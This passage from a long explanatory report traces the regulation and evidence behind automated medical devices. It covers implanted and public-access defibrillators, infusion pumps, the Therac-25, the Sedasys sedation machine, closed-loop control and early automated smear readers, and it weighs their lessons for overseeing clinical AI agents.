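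Engineers could answer the technical objections by building a device that worked. The last objection was harder to answer because it depended on how many people would benefit, and only trials could measure that.

Others accused Mirowski of building "a bomb inside the body", according to the Heart Rhythm Society's *First Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator (ICD)*. A large pacemaker company abandoned the project after two years because it saw no market, and a small firm, Medrad, took over. In 1975 the team implanted the device in five dogs, and it ended 17 of 18 episodes of fibrillation. When Mirowski showed a film of the experiments, some cardiologists accused him of training a dog to collapse and get up again. He convinced them by adding a recording of the heart's electrical activity to the film.

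On 4 February 1980, the surgeon Levi Watkins implanted the first defibrillator in a human patient, a 57-year-old woman who had suffered repeated fibrillation, at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. The FDA approved the device in 1985, when about 400 people had received one. Surgeons still had to open the chest to fit it.

### What the trials found

The FDA approved the implantable defibrillator 11 years before the first major randomised trial to show that it extended lives. The early evidence was mostly recordings of shocks ending fibrillation. These were persuasive for patients who had already nearly died several times, but they could not show how much longer such patients lived on average, because some fast rhythms end without treatment and a patient whom the device rescues may soon die of heart failure.

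The Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial (MADIT) tested implanted defibrillators in 196 people who had not had a cardiac arrest but were at high risk of one. All had survived a heart attack and had weakened hearts and short runs of ventricular tachycardia. Doctors could also provoke a dangerous rhythm in them that a drug did not suppress. *Improved survival with an implanted defibrillator in patients with coronary disease* (1996) reports that over 27 months on average, 15 of the 95 patients with defibrillators died, compared with 39 of the 101 who received conventional treatment. The device cut the risk of death by an estimated 54 per cent, but because the trial was small, the true reduction could plausibly have been from 18 to 74 per cent.

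The AVID trial enrolled 1,016 people who had survived a near-fatal heart rhythm. It gave half defibrillators and the other half drugs, mainly amiodarone. After three years, 75.4 per cent of the defibrillator group and 64.1 per cent of the drug group were alive, according to *A comparison of antiarrhythmic-drug therapy with implantable defibrillators* (1997). The trial stopped early; investigators had planned to recruit 1,200 patients, according to NHLBI, the US government's heart research institute. AVID had no untreated group, so its results could not show whether the defibrillators had helped or the drugs had done harm.

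The Sudden Cardiac Death in Heart Failure Trial (SCD-HeFT) solved that problem by including a placebo. It randomly assigned 2,521 people with heart failure to a defibrillator, amiodarone or a dummy pill. *Amiodarone or an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator for congestive heart failure* (2005) reported that, over a median of almost four years, 22 per cent of patients died with the defibrillator, 28 per cent with amiodarone and 29 per cent with the placebo. After five years the defibrillator had lowered the death rate by 7.2 percentage points, or about one death for every 14 patients who received it. Lown had been wrong about the device's usefulness, but most people who received one for prevention did not live longer because of it during that time.

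The benefit may also have shrunk after six years. The American College of Cardiology's *Sudden Cardiac Death in Heart Failure Trial* (2010) notes that this is hard to judge, because more than half of the patients in the comparison groups eventually received defibrillators.

Doctors still disagree about who should have an implanted defibrillator. In 2016 the DANISH trial found that the device did not significantly reduce overall deaths among people whose heart failure did not come from coronary disease. *Temporal trends in the primary prevention of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator selection* (2026) argues that this result should not deter doctors from using defibrillators in suitable patients, because they still treat many dangerous rhythms in this group. But the number of treated rhythms overstates the number of lives saved, because some of those rhythms would have ended on their own.

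### Unnecessary shocks

Doctors initially programmed defibrillators to act fast, believing that any delay could be fatal. As a result, the devices often treated rhythms that were harmless or about to end. In an analysis of a later trial, MADIT II, rapid rhythms from the heart's upper chambers caused more than 80 per cent of inappropriate shocks. Patients who received them were twice as likely to die as those who did not. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* attributes the higher death rate to the shocks, but a failing heart can cause both the rapid rhythms and the deaths.

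The randomised trial MADIT-RIT could separate these explanations better. It assigned 1,500 patients to three ways of programming the same kind of device. The table shows how long a fast heart rhythm had to last under each before treatment began.

| Programming | 170–199 beats a minute | 200–249 beats a minute | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
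| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

Over an average of 1.4 years, about 20 per cent of the patients with conventional programming received unnecessary treatment, compared with roughly 4 per cent in the other two groups. These figures include painless bursts of pacing as well as shocks. High-rate programming also cut the risk of death by 55 per cent. Deaths were not the trial's main outcome, so the size of that effect is uncertain, but the result is strong evidence against the belief that faster treatment is safer.

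Other trials had similar results. In ADVANCE III, which had 1,902 patients, AbuBaha and colleagues report that requiring 30 fast intervals out of 40 instead of 18 out of 24 reduced wrong shocks from 11.6 to 5.1 per 100 patients a year. Patients did not faint or die more often. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* reports that, with modern programming, about 7 per cent of patients receive a wrong shock within four years. It proposes asking patients to confirm through a mobile app whether they need treatment, which would add human approval to a machine that has worked without it since 1980.

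Not everyone got the better settings at once, because a defibrillator keeps its programming until a clinic changes it. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* (2022) points out that far more people have devices programmed before the trials than receive new devices each year.

### The 1976 device law

Pacemakers were sold in the United States for more than a decade before federal law required a review of new medical devices. Until then, each state supervised devices as it saw fit. Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device introduced in 1970, caused serious infections and several deaths. The amendments created the three risk classes and premarket approval.

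The law let devices already on the market remain on sale until the FDA asked for evidence, and new devices similar to them could be sold after 510(k) clearance. In 2005 the FDA gave 510(k) clearance to 3,148 devices and premarket approval, which is stricter, to only 32. It did not require premarket approval for all the older types of pacemaker until 2012. Implanted defibrillators arrived after the law and needed premarket approval.

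The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application made by that route. It weighs a device's benefits against its risks and the available alternatives, so it can approve a dangerous device for patients who have no better option. Makers need permission for any later change that affects safety, and must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions.

### Guidant and Sprint Fidelis

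Even the strict route depends on makers to report what goes wrong. In March 2005 Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old student with an implanted defibrillator, died on a cycling trip in Utah. His device, made by the US company Guidant, had short-circuited when it should have delivered a shock. Guidant had known about the fault since 2002 and had fixed it in new devices, but it kept selling older stock and did not tell doctors. It warned them in May 2005, when *The New York Times* was about to publish the story. Guidant later pleaded guilty to criminal charges over its reports to the FDA, and a court ordered it to pay more than $296 million.

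Two years later, the problem was in the leads, the wires that carry signals from the heart to a defibrillator and shocks back to the heart. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis leads were thinner than earlier ones, and some broke. A broken lead can produce electrical noise that resembles a very fast heartbeat, so a defibrillator whose program is working correctly may repeatedly shock a heart that is beating normally. The defibrillator may also fail to deliver a shock that the patient needs.

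Medtronic's *Urgent Medical Device Information*, a letter to doctors in October 2007, reported about 268,000 implanted leads, 665 confirmed fractures and five deaths to which a fracture may have contributed. That is about one fracture for every 400 leads, but Medtronic had counted only fractures in leads that doctors had returned, so the true number was probably higher. The company stopped selling the leads, and the FDA listed the device's design as the cause of the recall. The FDA had approved the leads in 2004 as a change to an existing product, without requiring a new clinical trial.

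Most patients with recalled leads kept them and relied on monitoring, because removing a lead can tear a vein or the heart.

Remote monitoring made unattended implants safer. A transmitter in the patient's home collects data from the implant and sends it to the clinic, where staff can see which abnormal rhythms the device has treated, as well as battery problems and signs of a damaged lead, without waiting for the next appointment. Medtronic used data from 25,000 remotely monitored devices to investigate its Sprint Fidelis leads. It later released software that checked for early signs of a lead fracture, sounded an alarm and made the device wait longer before giving a shock.

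Wireless links also give attackers a way in. In 2017 the FDA announced a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, after finding that someone nearby could change their settings. The FDA knew of no patient harmed this way.

### Lawsuits over approved devices

Premarket approval protects manufacturers as well as patients. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court considered a balloon catheter that had burst in Charles Riegel's heavily calcified coronary artery. His doctor had used it there against the label's instructions and had inflated it to ten atmospheres, above its limit of eight. Riegel and his wife argued that Medtronic had designed and labelled the catheter badly.

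The court ruled eight to one that the 1976 law bars most such claims in state courts if the FDA has given a device premarket approval. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in his opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, that a jury sees the person a device injured but not the patients it helped. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented, found it hard to believe that Congress had meant to take away injured patients' legal remedies without saying so.

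Patients can still sue if a maker broke the FDA's rules. They can also sue over devices that have only 510(k) clearance, as the court had decided in 1996 in a case about a pacemaker lead. The makers of the most strictly reviewed devices therefore have the strongest protection from lawsuits.

In 2009 a federal judge relied on *Riegel* to dismiss many of the heart patients' claims over Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis defibrillator leads. Medtronic agreed in 2010 to pay $268 million to settle the litigation, without admitting fault.

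### Defibrillators for bystanders

Automated external defibrillators (AEDs) make the same kind of decision in airports, offices and sports grounds. A bystander sticks two pads on the chest of someone who has collapsed, and the device analyses the heart rhythm through them. If it detects a rhythm that a shock could correct, it charges and tells everyone to stand clear.

Most automated external defibrillators deliver a shock only when a bystander presses a button, so a person formally approves it. But the bystander usually cannot read a heart rhythm, and the device will not deliver a shock unless its program recommends one. The bystander's main job before pressing the button is to make sure nobody is touching the patient. Some models have no shock button and deliver the shock automatically after a warning.

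The American Heart Association recommended in 1997 that these devices detect at least 90 per cent of cases of obvious ventricular fibrillation and advise a shock for fewer than 1 per cent of normal rhythms. The target for false alarms is stricter because a shock can endanger someone whose heart is beating normally.

The Public Access Defibrillation trial tested whether lay volunteers could use AEDs effectively. It trained about 19,000 volunteers at 993 sites such as shopping centres and blocks of flats. Volunteers at half of the sites learned only to give chest compressions and rescue breaths, while those at the other half also had AEDs. Of the 128 people who had a cardiac arrest at sites with AEDs, 30 survived, compared with 15 of 107 at the other sites. The investigators recorded no inappropriate shocks. In 2004, the year the results were published, the FDA allowed a company to sell an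 AED for home use without a prescription.

The FDA had originally cleared AEDs through the easier 510(k) route. In 2015, after about 72,000 reports of failures in less than ten years, it began requiring premarket approval. Many of the faults involved batteries and other components, so the machine's reading of the heart rhythm was often more dependable than its hardware.

### Defibrillators as a model for AI agents

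In *Beyond Terminator Narratives*, the cardiologist Modi (2026) proposes the implanted defibrillator as a precedent for agentic AI, meaning systems that monitor patients' data and start actions with little human input. Modi argues that doctors accepted the defibrillator without demanding perfect detection because it worked within explicit limits. Clinics can program its detection zones, its treatments escalate in steps, clinicians can override it, and its records let them check what it did. Makers, clinicians and health systems also had clear responsibilities. Modi wants AI agents to have a similarly defined scope, with monitoring for declining performance and a procedure for unexpected outputs.

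Programmable limits and stepped treatment may explain why the use of defibrillators spread later, but they cannot explain why the FDA originally approved the device in 1985. Doctors could not program its detection rate until 1988. Stepped treatment, which tries painless pacing before a shock, arrived in the early 1990s.

Records of each action also revealed less than Modi's argument implies. For years, clinics could see unnecessary shocks in their patients' records, but those records could not show whether the devices could safely have waited longer before treating. Establishing that took randomised trials such as MADIT-RIT. Although responsibilities were formally clear, Guidant withheld information that doctors needed to meet theirs.

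The comparison is weakest on scope, because a defibrillator has one function and can only wait, pace or deliver a shock. Engineers can test it on thousands of recorded rhythms, and researchers can count deaths and wrong shocks in a trial. An AI agent that orders tests, changes drugs and sends messages can make many more kinds of mistake, and reviewers may not be able to tell from a log why it acted as it did. Modi acknowledges that some AI systems are partly opaque and considers continuous monitoring essential for them.

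He also acknowledges that the evidence differs, since hospitals often introduce clinical AI after tests on past data, without randomised trials of patients' outcomes. The major defibrillator trials came after the devices were first used, but before doctors began implanting them widely as prevention. By 1990, six years before the MADIT results, about 12,000 people had a defibrillator. Most of them had already survived a cardiac arrest or a similar emergency, and doctors had little else to offer them. An AI agent that handles routine care usually replaces a clinician who could do the job, so its makers have a weaker case for starting before a trial.

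### Adding AI to heart devices

Much of the current research uses AI to help doctors choose and program implants. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (2025) describes a model that uses nine clinical measurements to predict who will benefit from a pacemaker that coordinates the heart's two lower chambers. Its developers released it as a public calculator to help doctors and patients decide together.

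*Artificial intelligence in ventricular arrhythmias and sudden cardiac death* (2025) recommends that AI tools in this field assist clinicians rather than act alone. It cites interviews with patients at risk of sudden death, who wanted doctors to be responsible for final decisions. On this view, AI may advise on whether a patient should have a defibrillator, but a doctor must decide. Once the patient has one, the device follows fixed rules and can deliver a shock without anyone's approval.

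AbuBaha and colleagues consider future devices that learn from each patient's responses. They focus on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns which ones earn the highest score. In a heart device, the program might gain points for restoring a stable rhythm and lose them for an unnecessary shock. So far the evidence comes from computer simulations, and trial and error on a living patient could be fatal.

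They would let the learned program propose an action and have a second program, with fixed rules, block anything outside approved limits. This can prevent a wrong shock, but it doesn't help if the learned program fails to propose a shock during fibrillation. For that, the second program would also need to be able to start treatment itself, as the fixed-rule programs in today's defibrillators do.

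## Infusion pumps and automated sedation, 1970s to 2026

Electronic infusion pumps spread through hospitals in the 1970s, automating a job that nurses had done by adjusting a clamp and counting drops. FDA's *White Paper* (2010), which announced a campaign to make pumps safer, cites an estimate that US hospitals and other healthcare settings had more than two million infusion pumps in 2006.

These pumps run open loop, at whatever rate a nurse has entered. A basic pump has no information about which drug is in the bag, so it can deliver a fatal dose without malfunctioning.

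### A tenfold programming error

Around 2000, manufacturers began selling "smart pumps" with drug libraries, in which each hospital records the usual concentrations and dose limits of its drugs. If a nurse enters a dose above a "soft" limit, the pump warns the nurse, who can confirm the dose anyway. If the dose is above a "hard" limit, the pump will not start.

Suppose a doctor orders 1,000 units an hour of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause severe bleeding. The bag contains 100 units per millilitre, so the correct rate is 10 millilitres an hour. The nurse types 100 by mistake, which would give the patient 10,000 units an hour. A basic pump accepts the entry, because 100 millilitres an hour is an ordinary rate for salt water.

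The nurse may not have made a mistake. The FDA describes a software fault called "key bounce", in which a pump occasionally registered one press of the zero key as two.

If the hospital's library has a soft limit of 2,000 units an hour and a hard limit of 4,000, the hard limit catches this error. But if another patient needs only 300 units an hour, an extra zero produces 3,000, which exceeds only the soft limit. A hurried nurse may dismiss that warning. A nurse who enters 1,900 instead of 1,000 gets no warning. Tighter limits would catch more errors, but they would also interrupt correct orders more often, and nurses would learn to ignore the warnings.

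A smart pump's dose limits protect patients only when nurses use the drug library that stores them. In 2005 Rothschild and colleagues reported a controlled trial of smart pumps in 744 heart surgery patients. The pumps did not significantly reduce serious medication errors, and nurses bypassed the library for about a quarter of infusions.

### The Therac-25

A hard limit is itself software, and relying on software alone can be dangerous. For example, between June 1985 and January 1987 the Therac-25, a radiation machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave massive overdoses to six people in the United States and Canada. At least three died from their injuries.

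The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. The strong beam was safe only with the target in place. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that cut off the beam if the parts were in the wrong position. The manufacturer left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the parts' position.

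At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The program missed part of the correction because it was still setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. The machine fired the strong beam without the target, giving the patient roughly 100 times the intended dose. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54", and the operator, who was used to harmless faults, pressed a key to continue.

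An earlier model, the Therac-20, had a similar software error, but its interlocks stopped the beam, so nobody had noticed the danger. The manufacturer's safety analysis had put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, a figure no amount of testing could have supported.

### The FDA's 2010 pump initiative

Pumps caused harm less dramatically, through many different faults. From 2005 to 2009 the FDA received about 56,000 reports of infusion pump incidents, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Fourteen were Class I, the most serious kind, meaning that using the device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. The reports included more than 500 deaths, according to FDAnews' *FDA Targets Infusion Pumps in First Classwide Action* (2010). A report does not prove that the pump caused the death, but many incidents go unreported.

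The problems affected many manufacturers and types of pump. The FDA accepted that users had made some of the errors, but traced many to poor design and engineering. It identified three main causes:

- Software defects made pumps deliver the wrong dose, miss an alarm or sound one for no reason.
- Confusing screens led to programming mistakes, for example by not showing whether the nurse should enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms.
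- Mechanical and electrical faults included broken housings, batteries that failed early, and fires.

In April 2010 the FDA acted against infusion pumps as a class for the first time. Medical Device Network reported that the agency also ordered the US manufacturer Baxter to recall and destroy all 200,000 of its Colleague pumps in the country, because the company had failed for years to correct serious faults.

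The FDA had been reviewing most pumps through the 510(k) route, which compares a new device with one already on the market and offers little protection if the older device is badly designed. New draft guidance asked manufacturers for detailed engineering information and for tests where people would use the pump, such as a hospital ward or a home. The agency also offered to check manufacturers' code for errors before they applied for clearance.

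The guidance also asked each manufacturer for a safety case. In the heparin example, the manufacturer might claim that a faulty key cannot cause an overdose. It would support the claim with an argument, perhaps that the software ignores a second signal arriving too soon after the first, and with evidence from tests of worn keypads. A reviewer could then challenge a particular step, perhaps by asking whether the tests included a keypad wet with disinfectant. The FDA kept the request for a safety case in its final guidance in 2014.

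The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, a later web page, says that the agency successfully carried out its planned actions. Those actions did not necessarily make pumps safe, and serious recalls have continued. In 2020 the US company BD recalled about 774,000 Alaris pumps, partly because of software errors that could delay or interrupt treatment. It largely stopped selling them in the United States until the FDA cleared an updated version in 2023.

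In 2025 Baxter warned hospitals that its Novum IQ pump could deliver too little of a drug, and reported 79 serious injuries and two deaths. The FDA had cleared the pump in 2024, long after the agency began asking for safety cases. Hospitals have still kept using infusion pumps, because adjusting millions of drips by hand would be less accurate and would need far more nurses.

### How Sedasys worked

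Sedasys, a sedation machine from the US company Johnson & Johnson, went further than an infusion pump by monitoring the patient and adjusting the dose. It sedated people while a doctor passed a camera through the bowel (colonoscopy) or down the throat (upper endoscopy).

The drug was propofol, which works within about a minute and wears off quickly. A little too much can stop a patient's breathing, and it has no antidote. Its US label restricts it to people trained in general anaesthesia, so gastroenterologists working without an anaesthesia professional usually gave midazolam, a slower sedative, with an opioid. *Automation and Anesthesia* (Ready, 2015) quotes the health policy researcher Soeren Mattke calling Sedasys "a patch" around the label restriction. Sedasys was partly meant to let gastroenterologists use propofol without an anaesthesia professional.

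A member of the medical team entered a dose rate, initially no more than 75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, or 6 milligrams a minute for an 80-kilogram patient. The machine calculated a starting dose, delivered it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate. If the patient became uncomfortable, the team could press a button for an extra dose (20 milligrams for the same patient) at most once every 90 seconds.

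The machine monitored oxygen in the blood, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. Through an earpiece, a recorded voice also told the patient to squeeze a vibrating handset. A patient who failed to respond might be too deeply sedated, so the machine limited further increases in the dose. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) sets out the main automatic responses:

| Reading | Automatic response |
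|---|---|
| Blood oxygen below 96 per cent | Raises the oxygen supply |
| Blood oxygen at 92 per cent | Pauses propofol, then restarts it at a lower rate after recovery |
| Blood oxygen at 88 per cent or less | Raises the oxygen supply again |
| Blood oxygen at 85 per cent or less, or breathing stops | Stops propofol until a clinician restarts it |
| Abnormal heart rate or blood pressure | Sounds an alarm but does not change the dose |

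The machine left the dose unchanged when blood pressure was abnormal because the drug might not be the cause. Stretching the bowel, for example, can trigger a reflex that lowers blood pressure.

Sedasys could reduce or stop the drug unattended, but only a person could increase it. This made sense because too little sedation causes discomfort, while too much can kill. But the team could still give an extra dose after the patient had stopped breathing, and the machine would only warn against it.

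### The pivotal trial

In 2007 Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon Endo-Surgery tested Sedasys in a randomised trial of 1,000 patients at eight sites. Patients received either propofol from the machine or the usual midazolam and opioid. Nurses without training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs in both groups, under a gastroenterologist's direction.

The main outcome combined how often, how far and for how long a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90 per cent. If it stayed at 86 per cent for 30 seconds, for instance, the patient would score 4 × 30, or 120. Episodes of 15 seconds or less did not count.

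| Outcome | Sedasys | Usual drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Average low-oxygen score, colonoscopy | 17.8 | 98.8 |
| Average low-oxygen score, upper endoscopy | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Average recovery time, colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Doctors' satisfaction out of 100, colonoscopy | 92 | 76 |
| Patients more deeply sedated than intended | 12 of 496 | 5 of 504 |

The difference in low oxygen was statistically significant for colonoscopy but not for upper endoscopy. Two sites scored much worse than the others in both groups, but the colonoscopy result remained significant when the FDA excluded those sites.

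Nobody died in either group. By the 3/n rule, however, the absence of deaths among 496 patients rules out only death rates above about one in 165, and even that rate would be intolerable for a routine test. The excess of deep sedation, 12 to 5, could easily have arisen by chance.

### Refusal and conditional approval

In May 2009 an FDA advisory panel voted eight to two to recommend approval with conditions. The FDA's device centre disagreed and refused the application in February 2010. Its central concern was deep sedation. According to the FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011), five Sedasys patients briefly entered general anaesthesia, as did one in the comparison group. Ethicon replied that none of the five had stopped breathing or run short of oxygen, and that Sedasys patients had done better on the main safety measure.

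The trial could not establish whether this was a real danger. A patient under general anaesthesia may be fine until the airway closes, and a team without the right training may then be unable to reopen it. Five safe episodes suggest that the average episode is safe, but they are too few to show how often one would go wrong.

Ethicon and the device centre also disagreed about what Sedasys should be compared with. Ethicon had compared it with the drugs that gastroenterologists were already using. The centre wanted a comparison with propofol given by anaesthesia professionals, as the drug's label specified. Ethicon's choice was reasonable for a gastroenterologist who would otherwise use midazolam, but such doctors were becoming less typical. Between 2006 and 2015, the share of US outpatient colonoscopies with an anaesthesia professional rose from 16.7 to 58.1 per cent, according to the review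 *Developments in procedural sedation for adults*.

Ethicon appealed, but dropped the appeal in December 2011 when the FDA agreed to review its decision quickly, as FDAnews' *Ethicon Drops Sedasys PMA Appeal As FDA Agrees to “Expeditious” Review* (2011) reported. In May 2013 the agency granted premarket approval, with restrictions on almost every part of the machine's use:

- Patients had to be fairly healthy adults having a colonoscopy or upper endoscopy, and the sedation could be no more than moderate.
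- One trained team member had to manage the sedation and do nothing else during the procedure.
- An anaesthesia professional had to be on site and immediately available in an emergency.

The FDA was willing to consider removing the last restriction if two further studies went well. In the first, with 866 patients, a single failure by staff to respond to an alarm could keep the restriction in place. The second would follow 7,430 patients to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that no more than one in 1,000 needed rescue by an anaesthesia professional. The FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both as terminated.

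### The anaesthesiologists' opposition

The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) supported the FDA's refusal in 2010. Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* lists the society's concerns, including a lack of safety data and the machine's inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness. The FDA raised some of the same objections.

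Anaesthesiologists also had money at stake. Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015), a reprinted newspaper report, says anaesthesia fees for a colonoscopy could reach $2,000, compared with $150 to $200 for Sedasys. It describes years of lobbying against the machine. When approval began to look likely, the profession's leaders stopped trying to block it and pushed for restrictive guidelines. The ASA issued guidelines in 2014 without endorsing the machine.

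Anaesthesiologists were divided, however. According to a 2013 essay on the medical site KevinMD, Steven Shafer, a prominent Stanford anaesthesiologist, chaired the panel that guided the machine's development. A society of anaesthetic specialists created the training course that helped satisfy the FDA.

### Why Sedasys failed

By May 2015 only four US hospitals were using Sedasys. That month Ethicon began a Class I recall because unapproved disinfecting methods had damaged the plastic of the system's control unit. In March 2016 Johnson & Johnson abandoned the product. According to Gapinski's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, the company said it wanted to concentrate on businesses with better growth prospects, and it was already cutting about 3,000 jobs in its device division. The company did not blame anaesthesiologists or the FDA.

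Professional resistance probably delayed Sedasys and may have encouraged the restrictions on it. Resistance could also keep the machine out of individual hospitals. Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, adopted it with the support of its anaesthesiologists, because there were too few of them to meet demand. Otto Lin, a doctor there, told Ready that the hospital probably could not have introduced it if they had objected. But resistance cannot be the whole explanation, because the machine also had practical problems that would have put off willing buyers.

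The requirement for an anaesthesia professional on site was one of them. A large hospital already has such staff, but a small endoscopy clinic might have to hire someone, which would defeat the purpose of buying the machine. Nurse anaesthetists made this point in an article in the River Cities' Reader, though they also stood to lose work. The restriction was also hard to lift because doing so required studies of thousands of patients, and few hospitals were using the machine.

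The savings often went to someone other than the buyer. At Virginia Mason, patients and insurers no longer paid for an anaesthesiologist, but the hospital absorbed Ethicon's fee, which Lin put at about $50 a case. The hospital gained mainly from faster recovery and better access to sedation. A hospital in Toledo, Ohio, hoped that quicker recovery would let it add two or three colonoscopies to the usual 15 a day in each room. These benefits depended on how busy a hospital was.

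Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, attribute Sedasys's failure to its design and its restriction to moderate sedation. The machine could lower the dose by itself but not raise it, its dosing was too slow for short upper endoscopies, and moderate sedation did not satisfy patients or doctors. The last claim seems to contradict the trial, in which doctors rated Sedasys highly. But the trial compared Sedasys with midazolam, and many US patients and doctors had since become used to deep sedation from an anaesthesiologist.

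Caution also made the machine awkward to use. At the Toledo hospital, a nurse had to keep telling a patient to take a deep breath because the patient's oxygen level had triggered an alarm. Her readings were fine, according to the newspaper report, and an anaesthesiologist would probably have let her sleep.

Limited clinical value and weak savings therefore best explain the poor sales, and the restrictions made both worse. Johnson & Johnson gave up the whole business even though it also had approval in Europe and Canada, where the FDA's conditions did not apply. This is only weak evidence that the US label was not decisive, because the company may have needed American sales to make the product worthwhile.

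### What makers of closed-loop devices must prove

In September 2023 the FDA published nonbinding guidance on "physiologic closed-loop control", its term for closed loops that treat patients. The guidance covers the general problems that Sedasys had raised. *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (Marks, van Rheede and colleagues, 2025) applies the guidance to devices that stimulate nerves.

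A device's maker has to show that the sensor's readings reliably reflect the patient's condition, and also what happens when the signal is wrong or disappears. Clinicians set limits on the dose, and the device needs a fallback mode, such as a fixed safe rate, for when readings make no sense.

The controller must also remain stable in patients who respond differently to the same treatment. Suppose it corrects the dose every few minutes in proportion to the gap between the measured and desired level of sedation. In an average patient, each correction removes half the gap, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 10 and then 5. A patient who is five times as sensitive to the drug gets two and a half times the correction needed. Sedation goes from 20 points too light to 30 too deep, then 45 too light, and the swings keep growing.

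If each correction removes a fraction k of the gap between a patient's reading and the target, the gap after n corrections is (1 − k)ⁿ times its original size, so it shrinks only when k is between 0 and 2. Real patients are harder to control, because a drug takes time to act and a controller may add more before the last dose has had its full effect. Makers can test a controller on thousands of simulated patients, but they need evidence that the simulations resemble real patients.

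Finally, makers have to show that people can supervise the device. Marks and colleagues stress that the display must match the user's "mental model", or understanding of what the system is doing. A nurse may make a dangerous decision if they think a machine has stopped a drug when it has only paused it and will restart it automatically. The FDA's guidance also warns about complacency and loss of skill among staff who rarely need to intervene.

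### Closed-loop anaesthesia and ventilation in 2026

Anaesthetists in many countries give propofol by target-controlled infusion, in which they choose a drug concentration and a computerised pump calculates the infusion rate from a mathematical model of the patient's body. This is open-loop control, meaning that the pump does not adjust the rate to the patient's measured response. The method has been in routine use outside the United States since the late 1990s, but the FDA had not approved it when *Developments in procedural sedation for adults* appeared in 2022.

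Closed-loop anaesthesia adds a measurement, usually an index of brain activity taken from electrodes on the forehead, and adjusts the drug dose to keep the index within a set range. A 2014 article, *Robotic Anesthesia*, argued that only regulation, and no longer performance or safety, kept such systems out of ordinary practice. But it acknowledged that Sedasys could not prepare for discomfort at a particular stage of a procedure. A human anaesthetist can deepen the anaesthetic before the surgeon cuts, while a machine that relies only on brain activity has to wait for the patient to react.

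In her August 2026 presentation, Agler did not identify an approved system that conducts a whole anaesthetic alone. Ventilation is more automated. For more than a decade, the Swiss company Hamilton Medical has sold a ventilator mode in Europe that uses blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide readings to adjust breathing support and oxygen supply. Intensive care staff choose the targets and remain nearby.

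The FDA is also working with the US Air Force on closed-loop ventilation and with the Office of Naval Research on automated critical care. The military has a strong reason to want these machines, because a medic may have several casualties and no specialist to call. But that medic could not respond to every alarm at once. The FDA approved Sedasys only where one person watched a single patient and expert help was in the building.

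## Early computers that read slides, heart traces and mammograms, 1980s to 2017

Regulators had to consider whether machines could diagnose unattended long before deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most current image-reading AI. By the 1980s hospital machines were printing diagnoses on heart traces, and from 1998 US laboratories could let a computer file a cervical smear as normal without anyone looking at it.

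### Sorting cervical smears

A cervical smear, or Pap smear, is a sample of cells from the neck of the womb on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, a laboratory worker trained to read smears, searches tens of thousands of cells for a few that might turn into cancer. Most slides are normal, so the work is monotonous and abnormal cells are easy to miss. In the 1990s US rules required laboratories to recheck a tenth of their slides.

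According to In Vivo (1996), a trade magazine, scientists had been trying to automate slide reading for nearly three decades, with many failures. The FDA first approved AutoPap, a machine from the US company NeoPath, on 29 September 1995, according to its *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database. At first laboratories could use it only to recheck slides that a person had already read as normal.

AutoPap scanned each slide with a video microscope, first at low power to map it and then field by field. Its software measured features such as the size and darkness of cell nuclei, which are often larger and darker in abnormal cells. It combined the measurements into a score and ranked the slides by how likely they were to contain abnormal cells.

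NeoPath wanted laboratories to use the ranking in place of some human reading. An FDA advisory panel rejected the proposal in September 1996, according to Citeline's *In Brief*, and the company returned with new trial data. In January 1998 the panel voted eight to nothing for approval with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*. The FDA agreed that May.

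The approval record, *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, allowed the machine to mark up to 25 per cent of slides as needing no further review and required it to send at least 15 per cent for a second human reading. Laboratories could not use it on slides they considered high-risk, such as those from women with earlier abnormal results.

If a laboratory had 10,000 slides, the machine could file 2,500 without staff reading them. Staff would read the other 7,500 and reread the 1,500 with the highest scores, for a total of 9,000 readings, compared with about 11,000 under the old system.

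### The AutoPap trial

*The AutoPap system for primary screening in cervical cytology* (1998) reports the trial behind the decision. Laboratories first handled the slides in the usual way, with one person reading each slide and a random 10 per cent rechecked. They then put the same slides through the AutoPap process and settled disagreements by further review. The AutoPap process found significantly more abnormal slides than the usual method and raised fewer false alarms.

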